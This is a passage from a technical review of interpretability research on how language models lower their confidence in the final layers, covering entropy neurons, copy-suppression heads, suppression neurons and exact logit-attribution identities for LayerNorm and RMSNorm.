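Models also contain neurons that adjust predictions according to token frequency. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found that less confident predictions tend to be closer to the token frequencies of the training text. This is a sensible fallback, because without any information about what comes next, the best prediction gives each token a probability close to its overall frequency. They then looked for neurons that directly change the distance between the prediction and these frequencies.

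Their test resembles the one for entropy neurons. They fixed a neuron's activation at its mean and recorded the change in loss. Then they repeated the measurement after restoring the logits' original component along the frequency direction, the list f(v) defined earlier. The resulting reduction in the effect is the share that acted through token frequency. This share was about 0.6 for the clearest cases in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. Some other neurons had clearly negative values, meaning that their push along the frequency direction partly cancelled the rest of their effect.

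A frequency shift can raise or lower the model's confidence in its leading token. The Pythia 410M neuron described earlier, which lowers common tokens, did both. It reduced the model's confidence in correct predictions on ordinary text. On doubled passages, holding the neuron at its mean raised the entropy, so the neuron had been making the model more confident.

Word frequency also affects the output through fixed parameters. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found that removing the bias terms from the output step of BERT and GPT-2 made common words less probable and rare words more probable. In GPT-2, the bias b of the final LayerNorm adds c(v) = w_v · b to the logit of each token v, regardless of the input.

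On its own, c(v) cannot cause a late fall. The logit lens applies the same final normalization at every layer, so c(v) is present in both the earlier and the final readout and cancels when one subtracts them. (A lens that leaves out the bias would show a spurious jump toward common words at the last layer.) But the divisor does not act on b. If x(v) is the part of the logit that depends on the input, an entropy neuron turns x(v) + c(v) into

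z′(v) = β × x(v) + c(v) = β × z(v) + (1 − β) × c(v)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for moving an output directly toward the text frequencies, with c(v) in place of the log frequencies. In a model like GPT-2, a neuron that only lengthens the vector therefore also increases the relative weight of a fixed preference for common words, and it can change the order of two tokens. This could help explain why entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small changed the distance to the text frequencies much more than the token-frequency neurons did. LLaMA and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which has no b, so a change in the final divisor multiplies every logit by the same factor and does not change their order.

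### What happens without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through the divisor, fixing the divisor should disable them. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) permanently replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant in four GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They changed one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model a little further after each change so it could adapt. The resulting models predict text almost as well as before. For GPT-2 Medium, the loss on held-out web text was 2.764, compared with 2.739 for a control copy that had the same amount of further training but kept its LayerNorms.

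The researchers identified the same three leading entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, the control copy and the version without LayerNorm. Fixing each neuron at its mean increased the original model's loss but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm. Part of this result is guaranteed, because removing LayerNorm makes the divisor constant, so the neurons cannot change it. The experiment also shows that the neurons had no other noticeable effect and that further training did not give them a new function.

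The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. Its predictions had an average entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original model. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, was 0.034. For the original model, Baroni and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.0019 with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the intended figure is probably 0.019.

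These changes are in the direction we would expect if entropy neurons normally hold confidence down, but we can't attribute all of them to those neurons. The comparison is with the original model, which had no further training. Baroni and colleagues think the increase in overconfidence is too large for the neurons alone to explain, and suggest that attention and MLP blocks may cope badly with inputs that no longer have a standard size. On an unfiltered collection of texts, their largest model had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, while the median loss hardly differed (1.09 and 1.01). They suspect that extreme overconfidence on a very small number of sequences raised the average.

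The same models can be used to check direct logit attribution, a common method that computes a component's contribution to a logit with the LayerNorm divisor held fixed. In the original GPT-2 Small, these estimates for attention heads differed from the true direct effects by an average of 49% of the typical effect size. In the version without LayerNorm, the error was zero. An analysis of a late drop that uses only these estimates can miss flattening entirely, because an entropy neuron's estimated contribution to every logit difference is close to zero.

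### Do post-trained models use the same neurons?

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues observed the late drop in a post-trained model, one trained further to follow instructions. Such models often differ in confidence from their base models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons are responsible. To identify these neurons, they took the quarter of each model's last-layer neurons with the largest output weights, then chose the ten of those with the most uniform effect on the logits. They compared five pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and Mistral families. The two models in each pair shared eight to ten of their ten entropy neurons, and the shared neurons had nearly identical weight statistics. They concluded that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

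Du and colleagues compared only the neurons' output weights, but what a neuron adds to the stream also depends on its activation, which earlier layers determine. Post-training could make the same neuron fire twice as strongly without changing its output weights. The control copy of GPT-2 Medium had the same three leading entropy neurons as the original, yet fixing them at their means had a much weaker effect. A stronger conclusion would require measuring the neurons' activations, or the effect of removing them, in both models of a pair. Still, the overlap makes it likely that post-trained models can flatten their outputs in this way.

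### A small effect on the choice of answer

Pure flattening never changes which token ranks first. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) tests whether removing entropy neurons changes the top token. Its prompts state something false and then begin the same statement again, as in "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". A model can copy "Japanese" from the context, give the answer it learned in training ("English"), or answer something else. The researchers fixed a small set of entropy neurons at their mean values (12 of 8,192 in Phi-1.5) and counted how often the type of answer changed, always taking the most probable token. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of other neurons.

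| Model | Prompts with a changed answer type | Other answers that became copies (random sets) | Learned answers that became copies (random sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

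Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from context. In four of the five models, removing these neurons turned more "other" answers into copies than removing random neurons did. They also present the neurons as favouring learned knowledge over the context, but the last column clearly supports this only for Mistral. In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-3, removing the entropy neurons turned fewer learned answers into copies than removing random neurons did.

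Only the final normalization and the unembedding come after these neurons. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm, whose divisor cannot reorder tokens, so any switch in that model must come from the small part of the neurons' output that the unembedding passes on to the logits. The neurons' effect is therefore not perfectly generic, but it is close to generic at ordinary activations, since at least 99% of answers in every model kept their type. A small change in the logits is enough to decide a near-tie.

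The approximation fails at extreme activations. When Tighidet and colleagues set the neurons in Llama-3-8B to three standard deviations above their means, or to the highest observed value if that was lower, 99.5% of the answers changed type. A very large activation increases both the direct push and the divisor, and the direct push eventually outweighs the contributions from the rest of the model. Experiments that drive entropy neurons far beyond their normal range therefore don't test flattening.

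### Late losses of confidence on ordinary questions

Late losses of confidence also occur on questions where a model has no evident reason to withhold anything. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) applied the logit lens to MMLU, which consists of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. In Phi-2, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until about layer 22, then rose and levelled off by layer 26. Calibration error increased after layer 25, peaked around layer 28, and then declined toward the output, while accuracy hardly changed. After settling on its answers, the model became overconfident in them and then lost some of that confidence. The paper calls this last stage a confidence correction phase and reports similar trends in Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

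In the first of two tests for the cause, Joshi and colleagues removed the weakest 5%, 10% or 15% of directions from the unembedding. Accuracy hardly changed and calibration error rose in some cases and fell in others, so they infer that the null space contributes little. But this test doesn't block the route that entropy neurons use. Whatever a neuron writes into the null space lengthens the residual vector, which enlarges the normalization divisor even after those directions are removed from the unembedding. The result is therefore compatible with a large contribution from entropy neurons.

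One experiment averaged the directions in which Phi-2's last three layers move the residual vector. Adding a small amount of this average direction to the residual stream lowered the model's calibration error without reducing accuracy, including on other subjects and on a separate test of truthfulness. The direction does not lie mainly in the null space, so it probably reflects something besides the entropy-neuron mechanism. Directions of this kind did not carry over to Mistral or LLaMA-2. The correction phase was harder to isolate on reasoning tasks, where accuracy keeps rising through the layers.

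The same pattern appears in a Qwen model. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether news articles were real or fake. The models answered A or B, and the researchers randomised which letter meant which. On the original articles, a late correction appeared in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but with varying success. Llama-3-8B ended with a calibration error of 0.016 on the LUN dataset, while Qwen2.5-7B ended with 0.289 on GossipCop, a harder dataset.

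Singh and colleagues also tested articles that a language model had restyled, with fake stories in the manner of CNN or The New York Times and real ones in the manner of tabloids. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original value, and calibration error rose by 0.23 to 0.35. They conclude that restyling breaks the models' self-correction, but their figures for Llama-3-8B on LUN support a different reading. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so average confidence at the output must have been at least 0.85 on the original articles. On the restyled articles, accuracy averaged about 0.49 and calibration error about 0.335, so average confidence was at most about 0.82. The model was slightly less confident on the restyled articles, and its calibration worsened because it was wrong much more often. In that case at least, the late layers still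 lowered confidence, but by an amount that suited the original articles and was far too small for the restyled ones.

The two studies show that a leading answer often loses probability in the last layers on questions about history or the news, including in a close relative of the model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used. A similar loss for "yes" is therefore not remarkable by itself.

But neither study establishes that the drop in confidence is due to flattening. Calibration error is computed over many predictions and doesn't measure individual log-odds. If the last layers lowered the logits of all the answer letters equally, confidence would fall and accuracy would stay the same, but the cause would be suppression of a class of tokens. The last layers would also appear to correct overconfidence if the lens overstated the model's confidence at the intermediate layers.

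### Soft-capping the final logits

Some models flatten their logits by an explicit formula. Soft-capping replaces each logit z with

z′ = C × tanh(z / C)

where C is a constant and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Google's Gemma 2 models (2024) use a C of 30 for the final logits, so no logit can exceed 30 or fall below −30. Gemma 3 (2025) dropped the cap. The Qwen2.5 models have no such step, so soft-capping cannot be the cause of the late fall of "yes".

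Soft-capping is an increasing function, so it never changes the order of tokens. It also shrinks every difference between unequal logits, so the leading token always loses probability. The factor by which a difference shrinks depends on the logits themselves. With C at 30, logits of 10 and 8 become 9.65 and 7.82, so their difference falls only from 2 to 1.83. Logits of 30 and 28 become 22.85 and 21.96, and the same difference of 2 falls to 0.88. Adding a constant to every logit, which has no effect on the probabilities without soft-capping, now changes them because it moves the logits to a flatter or steeper part of the curve.

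If a model caps its logits, the lens has to apply the cap at every layer. If a researcher leaves it out of the intermediate readouts and compares them with the model's real output, the odds between two tokens with logits of 30 and 28 appear to fall from about 7 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1 at the last step, even if the last layers added nothing.

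## How a model pushes down one particular token

Entropy neurons weaken every token's lead at once, but other late components lower the logit of one particular token. The best understood of these is an attention head in GPT-2 Small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) label L10H7 in *Copy Suppression*. The label means head 7 of layer 10, counting both from zero, and the model has 12 layers, so the head is in the second-to-last one. It mainly lowers the logits of words that earlier layers predict because those words have already appeared in the text.

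### Copy suppression step by step

The next word after "All's fair in love and" should be "war". GPT-2 Small first leans toward a different word, and L10H7 then acts against it:

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", which is already in the text.
2. L10H7 attends from the last position back to the earlier "love".
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war" and every other token.

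McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression, and they use "negative heads" for heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens. Copying is a reasonable default, because most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, but it often predicts repetitions that don't occur.

At position t, an attention head writes

output(t) = Σ A(t, s) × W_OV x_s, summing over all positions s up to t

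Here x_s is the normalized state at position s, W_OV is a learned matrix, and A(t, s) is the attention weight. The attention weights for each t sum to 1 and determine which tokens the head reads. W_OV determines how reading a token changes the logits. McDougall and colleagues tested the attention weights and W_OV separately.

To test W_OV, they calculated, for each token in the vocabulary, how the head would change all the logits if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", whose appearance in a text is little help in predicting whether they will come next.

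To test the attention weights, the researchers fed the head the unembedding vector of one token, as if earlier layers had predicted it, and compared the head's attention scores for every token that could appear in the text. The predicted token got the highest score for 95.7% of predictions. The head might only be matching similar vectors, since GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. But the match was weaker when the researchers replaced the predicted token's vector with the vector that represents a token in the input, which suggests that the head responds to predictions.

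The account also holds on ordinary web text. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of cases where L10H7 affected the output most, which contribute half of the head's reduction in the model's loss. In 80% of the sample, the same token from the text was among the ten leading predictions just before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten it lowered most. For instance, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", where the next word is "passwords", the head lowers the prediction of a second "Adobe".

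### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted as the next token. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowers that same token. The share of the head's behaviour that copy suppression explains is

1 − D_kept / D_removed

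where D_kept is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the normal output and the output with only copy suppression left, and D_removed is the same quantity when the head's direct effect is fixed at its average. The result was 76.9%. It rose to 88.1% for the 1% of cases where the head mattered most.

The 76.9% figure depends on the measure. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect when measured by the net change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss for each token. The same procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, including heads that don't suppress anything. L10H7 scored highest, but its score is less impressive when compared with a baseline of 50% rather than zero.

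The head's trigger is less clear than its output. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the head's attention using only how strongly each token was predicted, they recovered 25% of its effect. They reached 61% by including related words and fitting a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary. The head's attention also depends on something else in the residual stream that they could not identify, so they don't claim to predict exactly when copy suppression occurs or how strong it will be.

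L10H7 also lowers close relatives of the word it attends to. In 42% of the cases examined, the attended token was among the ten most lowered, but another token fell further. That token was usually a variant of the same word, such as "prison" for "prisons", or the same word with a capital letter or a leading space. A head like this would lower "yes", "Yes" and " yes" together, so the drop would still be visible after adding up an answer's spellings.

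### Self-repair

Earlier researchers had found that L10H7 works against the right answer in indirect object identification, a task with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In GPT-2 Small, three name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. L10H7 and another negative head, L11H10, then lower the score for "Mary", though not enough to change the top prediction.

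Copy suppression explains why the heads lower the score of the correct answer. They do this to any word that earlier layers have copied from the text, whether or not it is correct, and in this task the copied word happens to be the answer.

It also helps to explain self-repair, which occurs when later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. If researchers ablate (disable) the name movers, "Mary" loses its main support. But the negative heads then have little to suppress, so they stop pushing "Mary" down, and the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks by less than expected. McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's share of the repair as

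(y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i), summing over all later components i

where x is a component's contribution to that lead before the ablation and y its contribution afterwards. The two negative heads accounted for 39%. Another part came from backup heads, which raise the logit of a name they attend to. They attend to "Mary" less while the name movers are copying it and more once the name movers are gone.

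The negative heads can compensate for each other in the same way. L11H10 suppresses a word less if L10H7 has already weakened the prediction, and more if L10H7 is missing. Removing one head can therefore understate how much it normally suppresses the word. A late head's negative contribution to an answer also depends partly on how strongly earlier layers favoured that answer, so its size will vary even if the head itself doesn't change.

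### Copying develops before suppression

In the Pythia models, copying and suppression develop at different times in training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the name task through the saved training checkpoints of three models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early on, all three get worse than chance at choosing between the two names. At its lowest point, after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160M model gives the correct name the higher probability in only 31.7% of prompts. Its text prediction in general improves throughout this period. Neither name is usually its top prediction then, and the wrong name gets an average probability of 2.4%, compared with 1.2% for the correct one.

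The wrong preference comes partly from heads that copy the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin selected these heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another, replacing the heads' output with an average from prompts where no name repeats. This raised the correct name's logit relative to the repeated name's by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the three models. In a second test, they changed only the name that these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name. The heads' support moved to the substituted name, so these heads copy a name from the text.

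The suppressing computation is almost absent at this point. Dahiya and Blondin found it by replacing each head's output with its average in the fully trained models and picking the head whose replacement hurt performance most. At the end of training, this head in the 160M model puts 93% of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name and strongly lowers that name's logit. At the model's low point, that share of attention is 0.9%. A thousand steps later it is 85%, and accuracy is recovering.

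They then copied the trained head's parameters into the same head at the early checkpoint and left everything else unchanged.

| Model | Trained model's logit difference | With the head replaced by its average | Early model's logit difference | With the trained head transplanted | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 3.79 | 1.13 | −0.75 | 0.85 | 35.3% |
| 410M | 3.09 | 1.34 | −0.70 | 1.88 | 67.9% |
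| 1B | 3.23 | 1.63 | −0.54 | 0.98 | 40.5% |

Replacing the head in the trained models cut the logit difference by 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59. These drops are large partly because Dahiya and Blondin chose the head for the size of its drop. After the replacement, the models still preferred the correct name in 78%, 90% and 99% of prompts, so other components also contribute.

The transplant is stronger evidence, because it played no part in choosing the head. Transplanting that one head reversed the early models' average preference, while transplanting eight randomly chosen heads instead closed at most 10.7% of the gap. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 still left the 160M and 410M models below chance, so training changes what the head computes, not just the size of its output.

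The suppressing heads in Pythia lower the score of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, whereas the negative heads in GPT-2 Small lower the score of the correct name. They may also have different triggers. The Pythia heads attend less to the repeated name when the first MLP block's output comes from a prompt without a repetition, so they depend partly on information about repetition. The experiments don't establish whether they also respond to an earlier layer's prediction of that name, as L10H7 does. But in these models, pushing down one particular token is a large part of how the right answer ends up ranked first.

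### Neurons that lower a whole class

The suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues described in GPT-2 lower a class of tokens, such as years, and stand out by the high kurtosis and negative skewness of their logit shifts. With X for a neuron's list of shifts, and μ and σ for its mean and standard deviation, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) gives the two measures as

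skewness = average of ((X − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((X − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

The kurtosis values here have 3 subtracted, so a normal distribution has a kurtosis of zero. An idealised neuron that lowers the logits of 300 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged would have a skewness of about −12.8 and a kurtosis of about 163. If it lowered only one token's logit, the values would be about −224 and 50,252. Real neurons shift every logit a little, so their values are much closer to zero. A neuron with negative skewness lowers the logits of its class of tokens only when its activation is positive.

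This condition matters for newer models, including Qwen2.5. Their MLP neurons have a gate, and the activation is the product of two terms:

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same neuron can add its output vector on one input and subtract it on another, because the second term can have either sign. They also note that reversing the signs of both w_in and the output weights leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. But this reversal turns negative skewness into positive, so skewness can't determine whether a neuron in a gated model suppresses or promotes its class, and researchers have to look at its activations.

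Gerstner and Schütze instead compare a neuron's input weights with its output weights. If the two point in opposite directions, the neuron tends to remove what it detects from the residual stream, and they call it a depletion neuron. In all 12 gated models they examined, including two from the Qwen2.5 family, the typical neuron reinforces its input direction in the early layers and leans toward depletion in the last ones. This suggests that removal is a normal part of what late Qwen layers do, but it doesn't show that they push down answers, because a direction need not correspond to a token or an answer.

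### Why suppression comes late

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that 11 ungated models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families follow the same order as GPT2-medium. Promoting neurons peak about 85% of the way through the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the final layers. They propose that a model first assembles candidates for the next token and then removes what it no longer needs. This order makes sense because a component that responds to a prediction can only act after earlier layers have made one.

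Lad and colleagues call the last stage "residual sharpening", but in the Pythia models the entropy of the logit lens distribution sometimes rises in the final layers. They explain that suppressing competing tokens sharpens the distribution, while suppressing the leading token flattens it, and they interpret the rise as a reduction in overconfidence.

The evidence for that explanation is indirect. Lad and colleagues showed that entropy rises in the same layers where suppression neurons are dense, but they didn't disable those neurons to see whether the rise disappeared. Some of the same Pythia models also have entropy neurons in their last layer, and these could produce the same rise.

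A suppression neuron's activity can be evidence that one of the tokens it suppresses will come next. Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a single neuron's activation whether the next token would end in "ing". The best classifiers used suppression neurons and did about as well as the model's own predictions. This fits the earlier finding that such neurons fire more often when a token from the suppressed class comes next.

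### A class of tokens or one answer

A suppression neuron's weights fix which tokens it lowers, and the input determines only how strongly. L10H7's target depends on the text and the earlier predictions, so it may be "love" in one sentence and "Adobe" in the next. A neuron that lowered all first names equally would leave the lead of "Mary" over "John" unchanged, but L10H7 reduces that lead because it attends to "Mary" more than to "John".

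The number of tokens a component lowers is a less reliable guide. L10H7 lowers several spellings of its target, and class neurons can single out one answer if their classes overlap. For example, if one neuron lowers capitalised words and another lowers expressions of agreement, both lower "Yes", but only the first lowers "No" and only the second lowers "yes". Neither neuron is specific to "Yes", but together they lower it more than "No" or "yes". A claim that a component targets one answer should therefore rest on how that answer changes relative to its closest alternatives on the input in question.

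### Targeted on one input, calibrating over many

On a single text, L10H7 clearly meets the definition of targeted suppression. It is an identifiable component, its push depends on the input, and it lowers one word and its variants. Over many texts, however, the same head makes the model less overconfident. McDougall and colleagues compared GPT-2 Small's output with and without each head's direct contribution. Most heads lowered entropy and increased overconfidence, but L10H7 did the opposite, and its effect stood out most. (They write that removing it makes the model underconfident, but their own chart implies the reverse, so they probably swapped the words.)

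An invented example shows how both descriptions can be true. Suppose that in each of 100 texts, earlier layers give 90% probability to a word that has already occurred, and 8% and 2% to two other words. The repeated word is right in 70 texts, the second word in 24 and the third in 6.

| | Before | Repeated word lowered by 1.35 | All logits multiplied by 0.515 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word (right in 70 texts) | 90% | 70% | 70% |
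| Second word (right in 24) | 8% | 24% | 20% |
| Third word (right in 6) | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Average loss (nats) | 0.915 | 0.761 | 0.773 |

Lowering the repeated word's probability makes it match how often that word is correct. This reduces the probability of the correct word in 70 of the 100 texts, but the average loss still falls because the total decrease in loss on the other 30 is larger than the total increase on these 70. Someone who looked only at the 70 texts would conclude that the component works against the correct answer, much as earlier researchers did when they studied L10H7 on the name task.

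Flattening has the same effect on the model's confidence in the repeated word, so a chart of confidence against accuracy for the leading word would look identical in both cases. As in the five-token example, the two cases differ in the ratio between the other words' probabilities, which stays at four after the targeted push but falls to about two after flattening.

A component can therefore be both targeted and calibrating, because "targeted" describes the operation it performs on one input and "calibrating" describes its function over many inputs. Flattening and a push on one token are still different operations, even when they have the same function.

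Negative heads may form for some other reason and improve calibration only as a side effect. McDougall and colleagues suggest that they may form because extreme confidence rarely lowers the average loss. With only two possible answers, moving from 90% to 99% reduces the loss by about 0.1 when the answer is right and raises it by 2.3 when it is wrong, so it lowers the average loss only if the answer is right more than 96% of the time. But the heads may instead form to correct naive copying. Dahiya and Blondin found that copying appears first and suppression later, which fits this second theory, although they don't know why training produces that order. McDougall and colleagues also point out that the reason a head forms may differ from what it does in the finished model. For interpreting a late fall, it is enough that the head reduces overconfidence over many inputs.

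Copy suppression can look like flattening even across many inputs. L10H7 attends more to a token when earlier layers predict it more strongly, so it tends to push the leading token down further when that token's lead is larger. If a researcher plotted how far each input's leading token falls in the late layers against its earlier lead, the points would slope as they do under flattening. Only comparing the leading token with other tokens on the same input can distinguish the two.

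This distinction limits what either kind of evidence can prove about a late fall of "yes". Even if the last layers improve calibration on thousands of exam questions, one of their heads may still push specifically against "yes" on a particular prompt. If researchers find such a head, it may lower any confidently predicted word that already occurs in the prompt. In that case, rewording the prompt to remove "yes" should weaken the push, and the head should act just as strongly against "yes" on geography questions.

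## Splitting the final-layer change into scale, frequency and answer-specific parts

Comparing the answer with other tokens on the same input takes two calculations. An exact identity traces the change in the logits to the final normalization and to individual attention heads and MLP blocks. A regression divides the same change into a scale factor, an effect of token frequency and a residual specific to the answer. Researchers need the identity to find causes, but it can't distinguish flattening from suppression by itself.

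### The identity for RMSNorm

Let U be the unembedding with the normalization's gain folded in, which means multiplying each token's vector w_v by g entry by entry. Let σ_ℓ be RMS(h_ℓ), the number that the normalization divides the layer-ℓ state by, and let Δ be the sum of everything that later layers add. The earlier and final logits are

z = U h_ℓ / σ_ℓ and z′ = U (h_ℓ + Δ) / σ_L

Since U h_ℓ equals σ_ℓ × z, it follows that

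z′ = (σ_ℓ / σ_L) × z + U Δ / σ_L

This split is exact. The first term is the earlier logits multiplied by a single number, and the second is what the later layers add directly to the logits. If the later layers make the vector a quarter longer, that number is 0.8.

LayerNorm requires two changes. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, which is a linear operation, so U can absorb it too, and σ becomes the standard deviation. As Baroni and colleagues note, the centring, gain and bias can all move into neighbouring layers, but the division can't. With c(v) again standing for the fixed amount that LayerNorm's learned bias adds to the logit of token v, the identity becomes

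z′ = (σ_ℓ / σ_L) × z + U Δ / σ_L + (1 − σ_ℓ / σ_L) × c

The last term is the shift toward common words described earlier, and its importance depends on the model. In GPT-2 Small, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 between c(v) and word frequency. Removing the bias raised the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies of its training text from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 Small, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in the two largest GPT-2 models.

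### Direct logit attribution

Δ is the sum of the outputs of all later attention heads and MLP blocks, so the second term splits into one part for each of them. A component with output m changes the log-odds of answer a against rival b by

(U_a − U_b) · m / σ_L

where U_a and U_b are the two tokens' rows of U. This is direct logit attribution. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) credits the method to Elhage and colleagues and to a 2022 study by Wang and others, and writes it out by layer and head while ignoring the normalization. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) keeps the normalization and gives every module's term the same RMSNorm scale. For BERT-like models, *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) had already divided the internal vectors into parts from the input, attention, feed-forward blocks and biases, carrying the LayerNorm gains and rescaling through every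 layer. For the logit of a single token, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) applies the centring described earlier to the unembedding vectors themselves.

A small total for a layer can hide large contributions that cancel. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) further divides each layer's contribution into features that a second network learns to extract. In one example, the final layer added a net 0.7 to the margin between two groups of tokens. Features related to verifying and checking added 3.5, but other features, including some for "assume" and similar verbs, offset most of that.

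Direct logit attribution holds the divisor at its actual value, which is fine for dividing up a sum. It becomes a problem when a researcher treats a component's share as the effect of removing that component. Baroni and colleagues define the true direct effect as the final logits minus the logits after subtracting m from the final state. For RMSNorm, the identity shows exactly how the two quantities differ:

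direct effect = U m / σ_L − (1 − k) × z₋m

Here z₋m is the list of logits without the component, and k is the ratio of the divisor without it to the divisor with it. The attribution includes only the first term, so the part it leaves out is always a uniform rescaling of the other components' logits.

The same rescaling causes the 49% average error that Baroni and colleagues measured in GPT-2 Small, with a wide confidence interval of 30% to 66%. They measured the error in the raw logit of the correct token. Rescaling raw logits also changes any constant that all tokens share, which cancels out in log-odds, so the error in log-odds could be smaller.

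### Why the first term does not measure flattening

The ratio σ_ℓ/σ_L can be far below 1 even when nothing has flattened, so it doesn't measure the scale factor β. The residual stream usually gets longer with depth, which *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) attributes to summing more vectors. If the later layers add an exact copy of h_ℓ, the vector doubles in length and the first term halves every logit. The second term adds the other half back, so the output is identical to the earlier readout.

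*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the angle between each block's output and the existing stream in Llama 3.1 70B. Near the middle of the network, the blocks switched sharply from erasing what was already in the stream to strengthening it. In such a model, the ratio of divisors alone would greatly exaggerate flattening in the later layers.

One can correct for this by splitting the update into a part along h_ℓ and a part perpendicular to it, as *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (2026) does for each layer's update:

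Δ = α × h_ℓ + Δ⊥, with α = (Δ · h_ℓ) / (h_ℓ · h_ℓ)

The parallel part rescales the state by (1 + α). Substituting this into the identity gives

z′ = cos θ × z + U Δ⊥ / σ_L

where θ is the angle between the earlier state and the final one. Any stretching has now cancelled, as it should, because RMSNorm ignores length.

Even this version doesn't isolate flattening, because two updates that are perpendicular in the residual stream can still change the logits in similar ways. For example, suppose the stream has two entries and the unembedding uses only the first. Token A's logit is the first entry after normalization, and token B's is its negative. Adding (2, −1.5) to the state (3, 4), which is perpendicular to it, gives (5, 2.5), with cos θ = 0.894. The first term shrinks the log-odds of A against B from 1.70 to 1.52, but the second adds 1.01, so the log-odds end at 2.53, about 1.5 times their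 original value. The distribution has sharpened even though the "scaling" factor, cos θ, is below 1.

The second term can also include an effect of token frequency. Kobayashi and colleagues' result implies that one direction in GPT-2's output space roughly orders tokens by frequency, so a component that writes along a direction like this raises the scores of common tokens and lowers those of rare ones, regardless of the question. The second term therefore combines flattening, sharpening, this frequency effect and changes to the scores of particular answers.

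### Approximations that miss the entropy neurons

Two recent papers attribute changes in logits while allowing for the normalization. *Simulated Adoption* (2026), a study of conflicts between a prompt and what a model learned in training, uses a first-order approximation. For a small update Δ to a state h, the logit of token y changes by roughly

(w_y · Δ) / |h| − (ĥ · Δ)(ĥ · w_y) / |h|

where |h| is the length of h and ĥ is h divided by its length. The paper calls the first term "semantic alignment" and the second "norm correction". The approximation breaks down for the mechanism that matters most here. If an entropy neuron writes perpendicular to the stream and in directions that the unembedding ignores, both terms are zero and the predicted change is zero. By the exact formula given earlier, an update a tenth as long as the stream scales the logits by 0.995, so the approximation works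 well. For an update three-quarters as long, it misses a 20% reduction in every log-odds.

Updates can be large in practice. In the video classifier that *READ* (2026) examines, the median block displaces the stream by 23.8% of its length and the first block by 97%. Ordinary attribution in this classifier also gives credit to updates that only stretch the stream. This error comes from the part of the readout direction that lies along the stream, which makes up 32–44% of the direction. *READ* avoids both problems by averaging the gradient along the path from the state before a block to the state after it. This makes each block's share exact, but the shares still don't show how much of a late fall is common to all tokens.

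### A fit with three parts

To measure flattening, researchers have to compare the complete earlier and final lists of logits. The simplest way is a linear regression across the vocabulary on a single prompt:

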